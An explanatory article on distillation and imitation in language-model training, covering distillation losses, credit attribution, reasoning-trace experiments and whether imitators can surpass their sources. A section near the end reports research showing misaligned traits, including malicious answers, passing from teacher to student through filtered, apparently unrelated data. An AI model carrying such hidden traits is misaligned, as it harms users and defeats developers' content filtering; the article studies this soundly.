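# Whether imitation or distillation explains new abilities in AI systems, and who has to prove it

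## What does it mean to say that an ability came from imitation?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training. A training program feeds the model examples and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model's outputs come closer to some target. The target may be text that a person or another model wrote, or it may be a high score for an answer that the model produced itself. So when a model solves problems that its predecessor could not, the improvement could have come from several sources. To say that the ability came from imitation is to say that the target was the behaviour of a person or another model. This statement combines several claims that have to be separated before anyone can test it.

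### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's account of how it built a model for mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks, reports that the company pretrained its earlier V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. All of pretraining is training on others' behaviour, and some of that behaviour now comes from other AI models. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books to train V3's base model, but found that some of the pages contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that its model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

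Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token prediction on a much smaller and better set of texts, made up of prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to reproduce the behaviour of the human annotators or the other model that wrote those responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training, introduced the term. The model writes an answer, a program checks it (by comparing a final number with the answer key, or by running code against tests), and only a verified answer gets a reward. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Nobody shows the model a worked solution, though people still choose the problems and supply the key. Tülu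 3 used SFT first, then preference tuning, and RLVR last. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Some of those pairs compared Tülu's own responses with other models', so preference tuning falls somewhere between imitation and learning from the model's own attempts.

The stages depend on each other, and the arithmetic of reinforcement learning makes the reason plain. In DeepSeek's version the model writes 16 attempts at each question. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, attempt $i$ enters the update with the weight

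$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The more an attempt's reward exceeds its group's mean, the more training raises that attempt's probability. If training rewards only correctness and all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains a success with probability $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%, so nearly all the computation is wasted. With a success rate of one in ten, the probability is 81%.

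Developers can give reinforcement learning some successes to build on by starting with a cold start, a first round of training on example reasoning traces (the written intermediate steps a model produces before its answer). A cold start is optional if the base model is strong enough. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did use a cold start for the released model, R1, mostly to make the output pleasant to read. It collected thousands of traces from R1-Zero, threw out the wrong and the unreadable ones, and had human annotators and its V3 model rewrite the rest in a more natural style.

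### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word has a strict and a loose sense, and arguments about copying usually concern the loose one.

The strict sense of "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which one network, the student, is trained to match the probabilities produced by another, the teacher. The networks were classifiers, which sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier gives a probability to every class, and the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. A good network will give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. A student that has to match all these probabilities learns something of how the teacher generalises,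 which it would miss if it saw only the label "BMW".

Very small probabilities hardly affect training, however, so Hinton and his co-authors softened them. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the teacher's scores are $v_i$ and the student's are $z_i$, the softened probabilities are

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

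where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution and makes the unlikely classes visible. Where the true label $y$ is known, the student minimises a weighted average of two terms:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\, T^2 \Big( -\sum_i p_i(T) \log q_i(T) \Big) + \lambda \big( -\log q_y(1) \big)$$

The first term penalises disagreement with the teacher, and the second penalises getting the label wrong. The best results came with a small $\lambda$. Softening scales the first term's gradients by a factor of about $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ restores the balance between the two terms.

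On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still learned from the teacher's probabilities, which indicated how much various other digits resembled a 3. After the researchers corrected one parameter that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

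A language model is also a kind of classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class, so the same loss applies at each position in a text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, compare training with this loss to a method that needs less compute, in which the teacher generates responses and the student is trained on them with ordinary SFT. The student then learns from the tokens the teacher produced, without seeing the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens.

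This is distillation in the loose sense, and it is about all that an outsider with ordinary access can do, because commercial providers sell text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay on the recent quarrels over copying, says the strict form is impossible through such a service because the provider does not expose the necessary information. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes one partial exception, an option that returned probabilities for at most five of the most likely tokens at each position. *SODA* (2026) treats text-only access as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and SFT on the teacher's text as the dominant method. Even a laboratory that owns the teacher may use less than the full distribution, because holding it for long responses often takes too much memory,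 as *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes.

An outsider with text-only access can do more than plain SFT. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when the network classified its responses as the teacher's. The student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts. GPT-4o graded the responses, so the result shows only how GPT-4o rated them on that kind of prompt.

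That method already makes copying others hard to separate from learning from one's own attempts, since the student practises on text it wrote itself. On-policy distillation in its usual form makes them even harder to separate. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores each token $y_t$ by the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, $\log \big( p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) / p_{\text{student}}(y_t) \big)$. A positive score makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Developers now commonly use this technique to merge several specialist models into one, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

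In many such mergers the specialists are the developer's own models, so the procedure counts as self-distillation, which means training a model on outputs of its own earlier or specialised versions. R1's cold start on R1-Zero's traces was largely self-distillation. In another variety, which Song and Zheng describe, the teacher is the same model given extra information, such as the solution to the problem, and the student learns to answer as if it had that information too. Self-distillation is a form of imitation, but the abilities it produces may owe nothing to anyone else.

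| Method | Who writes the text | What supplies the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People, and some other models | The text itself |
| SFT on human demonstrations | People | The text itself |
| Distillation, loose sense | The teacher | The text itself |
| Distillation, strict sense | Anyone | The teacher's probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities |
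| Self-distillation | An earlier, specialised or better-informed version of the model, or the student | That version's text or probabilities |
| RLVR | The student | An automatic check |

RLVR is the only method in which neither the text nor the correction comes from a model or person the student could copy. But RLVR always starts from a model trained by imitation, so any actual system has imitated something. The useful question is whether a particular ability came from imitating a particular source.

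### Three senses of "novel"

People who deny that an ability came from imitation often say that it is new, and this can mean three things.

Calling an ability new can mean that it is new to the model, which lacked it before some stage of training and has it afterwards. Even an ability copied entirely from a teacher meets this definition. It can still be hard to show that an ability is new in this sense, because the base model may occasionally display it without anyone noticing. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that a small Qwen base model already checked its work and backed out of failing approaches before any reinforcement learning.

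A "new" ability can mean one that was absent from both the model's teachers and its training data. Both conditions matter. Hinton's student model had no 3s in its training set, so a critic who inspected only that set would have concluded that it learned to recognize the digit without help, but its teacher could already recognize 3s. R1-Zero is a less clear case. It began stopping to reconsider its steps during reinforcement learning, for which no teacher model supplied traces. But DeepSeek reports that the base model's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant amount of written-out reasoning, and cites this as a reason reinforcement learning had plausible attempts to select from. The habit may have been new to the model's usual output, but nothing suggests that it was absent from the data.

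"New" can also mean new to the world, in that no person or system had done it before. A model that rederives a theorem from a journal nobody digitised has produced something that was absent from its sources but already known. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a laboratory's unreleased model finds a proof and the laboratory then trains a public model on it, the public model's proof will look new to everyone outside the laboratory, although its teacher found it first.

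### Four claims about a teacher's outputs

Accusations of copying have a similar problem. Someone who says that a model "was distilled" from another may be making any of these claims:

1. The developer obtained the teacher's outputs.
2. The developer trained the model on them.
3. That training raised the model's performance.
4. The model could not have reached that performance without them.

Each of these four claims is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence. Account records can show that a developer obtained a model's outputs, but showing that the developer trained on them requires its own records or some trace in the finished model. In the dispute over how much Chinese models derive from American ones, a count of queries sent to an American model is evidence that a developer obtained outputs, but it leaves the other three claims open. Outsiders can rarely see a training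 run, so it also matters who has to supply the missing evidence.

Training on a teacher's outputs does not always help the student. Interconnects remarks that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) reports a clear example. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters began with an average score of 39.17 over three tests of mathematics and science, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 40.77. When reinforcement learning followed a cold start on raw traces from a teacher of the same size, itself trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the final score was 38.60, slightly below where the model began. When GPT-4.1-mini tidied up the same traces before the cold start, the final score was 43.93. In this experiment, the teacher's outputs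 helped only after a second outside model had worked on them.

Experiments by Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the difference between showing that imitation helped and showing that nothing else would have worked. They gave two base models of 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Meta's Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example traces showing habits such as backtracking and checking, and trained Llama on these before the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30 to 35%, so the extra length was not the cause. Traces whose final answers were all wrong worked as well as correct ones, which suggests that Llama learned habits from Claude rather than solutions.

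On that evidence, Claude's outputs raised Llama's performance a great deal, but they were apparently not indispensable. When the same researchers instead continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits, Llama again caught up with Qwen. This alternative needed more text and a filtering step.

It is generally hard to prove that imitation was indispensable, because that requires showing that every other route would fail. People who make this claim often mean something weaker, that the other routes would have taken longer or cost more. Interconnects similarly describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for developers who cannot get enough chips. The weaker claim is worth making, but a benchmark score will not settle it because it concerns dates and budgets.

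### Counterfactual contribution

The third claim, that the outputs raised performance, at least has a clear definition. The counterfactual contribution of a source of training data is the difference between the model's performance with that source and its performance without it, with everything else the same. One measures it by training the model twice, with and without the source. But dividing each source's contribution by the total gain does not reliably give the percentage of the ability that came from that source, as the following invented example shows.

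| Score on some test | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher data | 10 | 12 |
| Teacher data | 40 | 70 |

Distillation and reinforcement learning together add 60 points to the base model's score. Adding the teacher data first raises the score from 10 to 40, so distillation contributes 30 points and reinforcement learning the other 30. Adding it last raises the score from 12 to 70, so distillation contributes 58 points and reinforcement learning 2. Both calculations are correct, so distillation's share of the gain is either 50% or 97%, depending on the order.

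Separately, the two methods add 30 and 2 points, but another 28 appear only when they are used together, which makes the total gain hard to divide between them. The cold-start arithmetic above explains how this could happen. The base model succeeds so rarely that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and the teacher's traces give it something. The 28 points are then the joint result of both methods.

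Averaging the two orders gives 44 points to distillation and 16 to reinforcement learning. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. It has attractive properties, such as shares that add up to the total, but it splits the 28 joint points equally, which is a convention about fairness and does not correspond to anything in the training run. Measuring how many points would be lost without each method does not give usable shares either, because the losses, 58 and 30, add up to 88 points when the total is only 60. When the two methods interact, there is therefore no unique answer to what share came from distillation. It is still possible to say how much worse this model would be without the teacher data, given the rest of its training, and here the difference is 58 points.

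How much the order of counting matters depends on the case. Cetin and colleagues tested all four combinations with a different teacher, which they had trained specifically to write useful explanations of known solutions. The base model scored 39.17, reinforcement learning alone 40.77, distillation alone 49.50 and both together 50.53. Distillation adds 10.33 points if counted first and 9.76 if counted last, so the order barely changes its share of the total gain, which is 91% or 86%. The evidence that the two methods barely interact is weak, though, because one of the three tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, and a single problem moves the average by more than the 1.03 points that reinforcement learning added after distillation.

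Even so, it is unclear what to credit for that share of roughly 90%. The teacher began as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, so in one respect this was self-distillation. But the teacher was first fine-tuned briefly on a public dataset of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its main training was reinforcement learning that rewarded explanations for making the correct solution more probable to a student model. The ten points could therefore be credited to distillation, to DeepSeek or to the teacher's reinforcement learning, depending on how far back one follows the data.

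## What does a model gain by copying a stronger model?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the results came close to the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these reports by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from public sources. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

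On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators did no better than before the fine-tuning and sometimes did worse. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and fell to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before the fine-tuning and 81% after it. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. Crowd workers without expertise mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

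Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions with answers. Training on these raised the same LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. So a teacher's outputs could raise a test score if they covered what the test measured. Covering everything ChatGPT could do would have taken an enormous dataset, and the researchers advised developers to build better base models instead.

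### What reasoning traces changed

By early 2025 developers could also train on a stronger model's reasoning traces, and the gains began to appear on objective tests. In the best-known case, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from R1 to train open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

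DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps using only reinforcement learning, and compared it with the distilled model of the same size. The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
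|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

This is good evidence that a developer who already has access to something like R1 will do better by copying it than by applying DeepSeek's reinforcement learning to a small model. It is weaker evidence about how imitation compares with reinforcement learning in general. R1 got much of its own ability from reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between applying reinforcement learning to a small model and applying it to a very large one whose outputs the small one then copies. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making R1. DeepSeek gave the distilled models only SFT, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would have raised their scores substantially.

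Base models had also improved a great deal since 2023, so the traces might not explain the gains. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, keeping the starting model fixed and altering only the traces. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, damaged them in various ways, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

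| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct traces without words such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| Correct traces with all digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Final solutions only, with all earlier steps deleted | 49.5 |

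The last row helps to explain the failures of 2023. Training on correct, fully explained solutions that left out the false starts and checks made the student worse than no training, and ChatGPT's imitators had to learn from roughly this kind of polished answer. The student needed examples that showed the work in order, from trying something to noticing a problem and going back.

In this study, the content of the reasoning steps matters, though less than their order. Training on correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points. Using traces with wrong answers instead lowered it by 3.2 points, a third of that gain, and randomising 70% of the digits lost almost half. People often cite the study for the claim that wrong traces work nearly as well as correct ones, which is true in absolute terms but overlooks how much of the gain was lost. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many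 sound steps.

### How few examples are enough

If students mainly learn a way of working, they may not need many examples of it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. The score reached 56.7% when a program stopped the model from finishing early by adding "Wait" to its reasoning.

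Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They contrast the AIME result with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuned models, but this makes the gain look bigger than it was. Their starting model was also Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which without any such training scored 16.7% in Li and colleagues' tests and 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues'. (Those two figures differ by only three problems.)

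These small datasets were also heavily selected. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a trace for each. They then discarded the questions that Qwen models could already solve and chose a thousand from the rest. A model trained on a random thousand from the pool, filtered only for quality, scored 36.7% on AIME instead of 50.0%. Ye and colleagues chose their problems from tens of millions, partly by checking which ones R1 and other reasoning models usually failed. Even a tiny dataset can therefore depend on stronger models to select its problems as well as to write its text.

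### Transfer or elicitation

The student may have acquired a new ability from the teacher (transfer), or it may already have had the ability from pretraining, and the traces only led the student to use it (elicitation). The difference matters for assigning credit, because if the ability was already there, some other prompt, dataset or reward might have brought it out just as well.

Muennighoff and colleagues favour elicitation, but call it a hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), discussing the same model, takes the result to show that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights". The result does not establish this. A pupil may learn long division from a handful of worked examples because she already knows how to multiply and subtract, but she has still learned something new. Similarly, the number of examples a model needs shows how much it had to build on, but not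 whether it already had the ability.

If traces merely switch an ability on, a small number should produce most of the gain. Cetin and colleagues report results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on different numbers of traces from R1. Its average over three tests was 53.23 without any traces, 65.60 with 1,000 and 71.47 with 17,000. The first 1,000 traces added 12.4 points and the next 16,000 only 5.9. This fits elicitation, but most kinds of learning also have diminishing returns.

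The gains continue with more examples. Li and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they went from 4,000 to 64,000 R1 traces, and training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples brought a Qwen model of the same size to 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues found no clear benefit from using all 59,000 of their examples, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

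A second test is how well the student performs outside the domain it was taught. Ye and colleagues report that LIMO beat models trained on 100 times more data by 40.5 points across ten varied benchmarks. The comparison is with other fine-tuned models, not the starting model, but it still counts against the idea that students simply memorise solutions. It is less useful for distinguishing transfer from elicitation, because a habit of checking one's work helps in almost any subject, whether the student has just acquired it or had it all along.

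A weaker starting model makes a better control. If the traces contain everything needed, a weak student should gain about as much as a strong one, but if they elicit abilities the student already has, it should gain less. In Cetin and colleagues' comparison, 1,000 R1 traces raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 3.2 points, about a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain, and 17,000 raised it by 7.4. DeepSeek's results evidently depended a lot on pretraining as well as size. After training on the same 800,000 samples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen model with 32 billion.

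The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.0% on AIME after training on 17,000 traces, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size reached 55.5%, partly because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek's distilled model solved more problems than that specialised base model even when both got many attempts at each, which is hard to explain by elicitation alone.

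What a model gains probably depends on how many of the stronger model's traces it trains on. A thousand well-chosen traces probably mostly elicit abilities that a strong model already has, while hundreds of thousands also transfer some new ones. Nobody has yet run an experiment that properly separates these two effects. It would need one teacher, a wide range of dataset sizes, and students that differ only in how much reasoning their pretraining text contained.

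### Letting the student write

All these students learned from text that someone else wrote. In use, however, a model continues its own text, including its mistakes, and so ends up in situations that its teacher's traces never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this known weakness by having the teacher score the student's own text, so that training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

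The scoring usually relies on a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions. At a given point in the text, summing over possible next tokens $a$,

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_a p_{\text{student}}(a) \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(a)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}, \qquad D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_a p_{\text{teacher}}(a) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_{\text{student}}(a)}$$

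Most on-policy distillation minimises the reverse divergence, which mainly discourages the student from giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Minimising the forward divergence mainly discourages the student from giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, asked how well this prepares a student for reinforcement learning. They prepared a Qwen3-8B student in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks.

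| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL) | 37.02 | 59.18 |

This is a real example of the interaction that makes shares of credit ambiguous. On-policy distillation added 0.54 points when measured before reinforcement learning and 7.28 when measured after it. SFT on the teacher's responses looked like the best preparation at first, with a gain of 1.27 points, but eventually lowered the score by 4.42. A developer who tested the students right after distillation would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order, and could have honestly reported that the teacher's scores hardly mattered.

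The usual benefit of a cold start, more early successes to reward, cannot explain the result, because the unprepared student solved 80.4% of a set of practice problems with 64 attempts at each, and the distilled one solved 80.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's while leaving it uncertain enough to explore. SFT made the student much more certain of its next token at points where reasoning could branch, which may have left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to try. Their explanation is a conjecture, since they measured the uncertainty but did not vary it separately.

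The advantage was smaller in a parallel experiment with models that also process images. On-policy distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored 63.02, and reinforcement learning alone scored 61.68. Switching to the forward divergence slightly lowered the score before reinforcement learning, from 60.66 to 60.17, but raised the score after it from 63.02 to 64.87.

Other work from 2026 supports an elicitation reading of on-policy distillation. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. They looked for problems that the student could solve only after distillation. Whenever they found a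 candidate in 256 attempts, they gave the original student 768 more and checked the solutions by hand. After these checks, no such problems remained. The original student could solve 73 of the problems at least occasionally, and the distilled one solved 65 of those far more reliably.

The teacher was descended from the student, so it may have had few new abilities to pass on. A stronger, unrelated teacher might have produced a different result.

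Cui and colleagues also studied a failure of on-policy distillation. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student, 99.4% of the student's responses ended up hitting the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote this way, but it gave high scores to long, repetitive text when the student produced it. A student can therefore learn a fault from its teacher's scores even when the teacher's own writing almost never shows it. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal this kind of copying.

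Some developers now combine distillation and reinforcement learning in one training stage. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's probabilities within each reinforcement learning update. When an attempt earns an above-average reward, the student's probability for a token can rise further if the teacher also gives that token a high probability. On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter base model trained this way scored 5.5 points higher on average than with standard reinforcement learning. Such a model has no separate distillation stage to examine, so measuring the teacher's contribution requires repeating the whole run without the teacher.

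### Stronger teachers, worse students

As a teacher model improves, the student distilled from it improves at first, but beyond some point the student gets worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* by distilling many combinations of teachers and students and fitting a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of training data and the teacher's own error. They attribute the decline to a capacity gap, meaning that the teacher can represent and learn patterns that the student cannot.

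They also worked out when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. If a suitable teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation produces a better student up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary training catches up. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly usually works better. These results concern strict distillation during pretraining and may not carry over to SFT on purchased text, but they support the view that distillation often saves resources without making anything possible that was impossible before.

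Cetin and colleagues also used reasoning traces from their specialised 7-billion-parameter teacher to train a 32-billion-parameter student. With 1,000 examples each, the student averaged 71.37 after learning from this teacher and 65.60 after learning from R1, a vastly larger model that scores 82.87 itself. With 17,000 examples, the gap shrank to 73.23 against 71.47. These results show that a teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to how much a student gains from it. They do not show that weaker reasoners make better teachers, because the small teacher was given the answers.

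### What can pass through unrelated data

Student models pick up more than abilities. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitators also became less toxic, because they had learned to decline offensive requests much as ChatGPT did. Their training data contained visible examples of this behaviour, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can also pass from teacher to student through data that appear unrelated to it.

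In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student model trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to about one in ten open-ended questions.

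The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

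$$\delta^\top \left( \eta J^\top J \delta \right) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The student can also acquire anything else that $\delta$ encodes, such as a preference for owls. If the two models started from different parameters, they have different matrices and the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers only one small step, but the experiments suggest that the effect persists through ordinary fine-tuning.

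This weakens developers' common assurance that a behaviour cannot have carried over because they removed all examples of it from the teacher's outputs. Filtering by content does not justify that conclusion when teacher and student share a starting point, as in most self-distillation. The developer would have to test the student for the behaviour or use a teacher built on a different base model.

Subliminal learning is much less of a concern when a company trains its own base model and then fine-tunes it on a competitor's text. It is also unclear how far the effect extends to skills. Cloud and colleagues got a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise, but their language model experiments tested preferences and malicious behaviour, not mathematical reasoning.

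Filtering can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which does not require a shared base model. Li and colleagues' student kept about two-thirds of its gain when the traces contained no correct answers, and about as much when they contained none of the telltale words. A developer could remove either from a competitor's traces and truthfully describe the data as filtered, while its model still gained most of the benefit of training on them.

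## Can an imitator outperform those it imitates?

As people normally use them, models that learned by imitation can outperform those they imitated, although most of the students described so far ended up below their teachers. Some people wrongly assume that an imitator can't do better, and conclude that a model trained on human text can never exceed human ability. Others make the same assumption when a model beats its supposed teacher, and conclude that it must have learned from something else.

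### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument for the rule needs four premises:

1. Training makes the model reproduce its sources' answers, each as often as the sources gave it.
2. For any given question, every source is equally likely to have supplied the answer.
3. In use, the model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities it learned.
4. The sources answered questions like those in the test.

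If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose there are $k$ sources, and source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A perfect imitator gives each answer with the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the average score on the test, then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \leq \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this result and then showed how easily a model escapes it. Each of the four premises can fail, and the third fails whenever someone changes one setting.

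### How errors cancel

That setting is the temperature, which Hinton and his co-authors raised to soften a teacher's probabilities. Lowering it sharpens them. If a model has learned to give answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, then at temperature $T$ it gives $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, which is the one its sources gave most often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the sources, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other.

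Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise picks one of 20 inferior moves, each with a probability of 3%. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so its chance rises to

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 20 \times 0.03^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.178} \approx 90\%$$

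Now suppose that half the time the players fall for the same trap, such as capturing a pawn offered as bait. They still find the best move 40% of the time and spread the last 10% evenly over ten other moves. Lowering the temperature then makes the imitator worse.

| Temperature | Best move, scattered errors | Best move, shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 29% |
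| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The imitator beats all the players when their errors are scattered and loses to all of them when they share one common mistake, even though the players are equally good in both cases.

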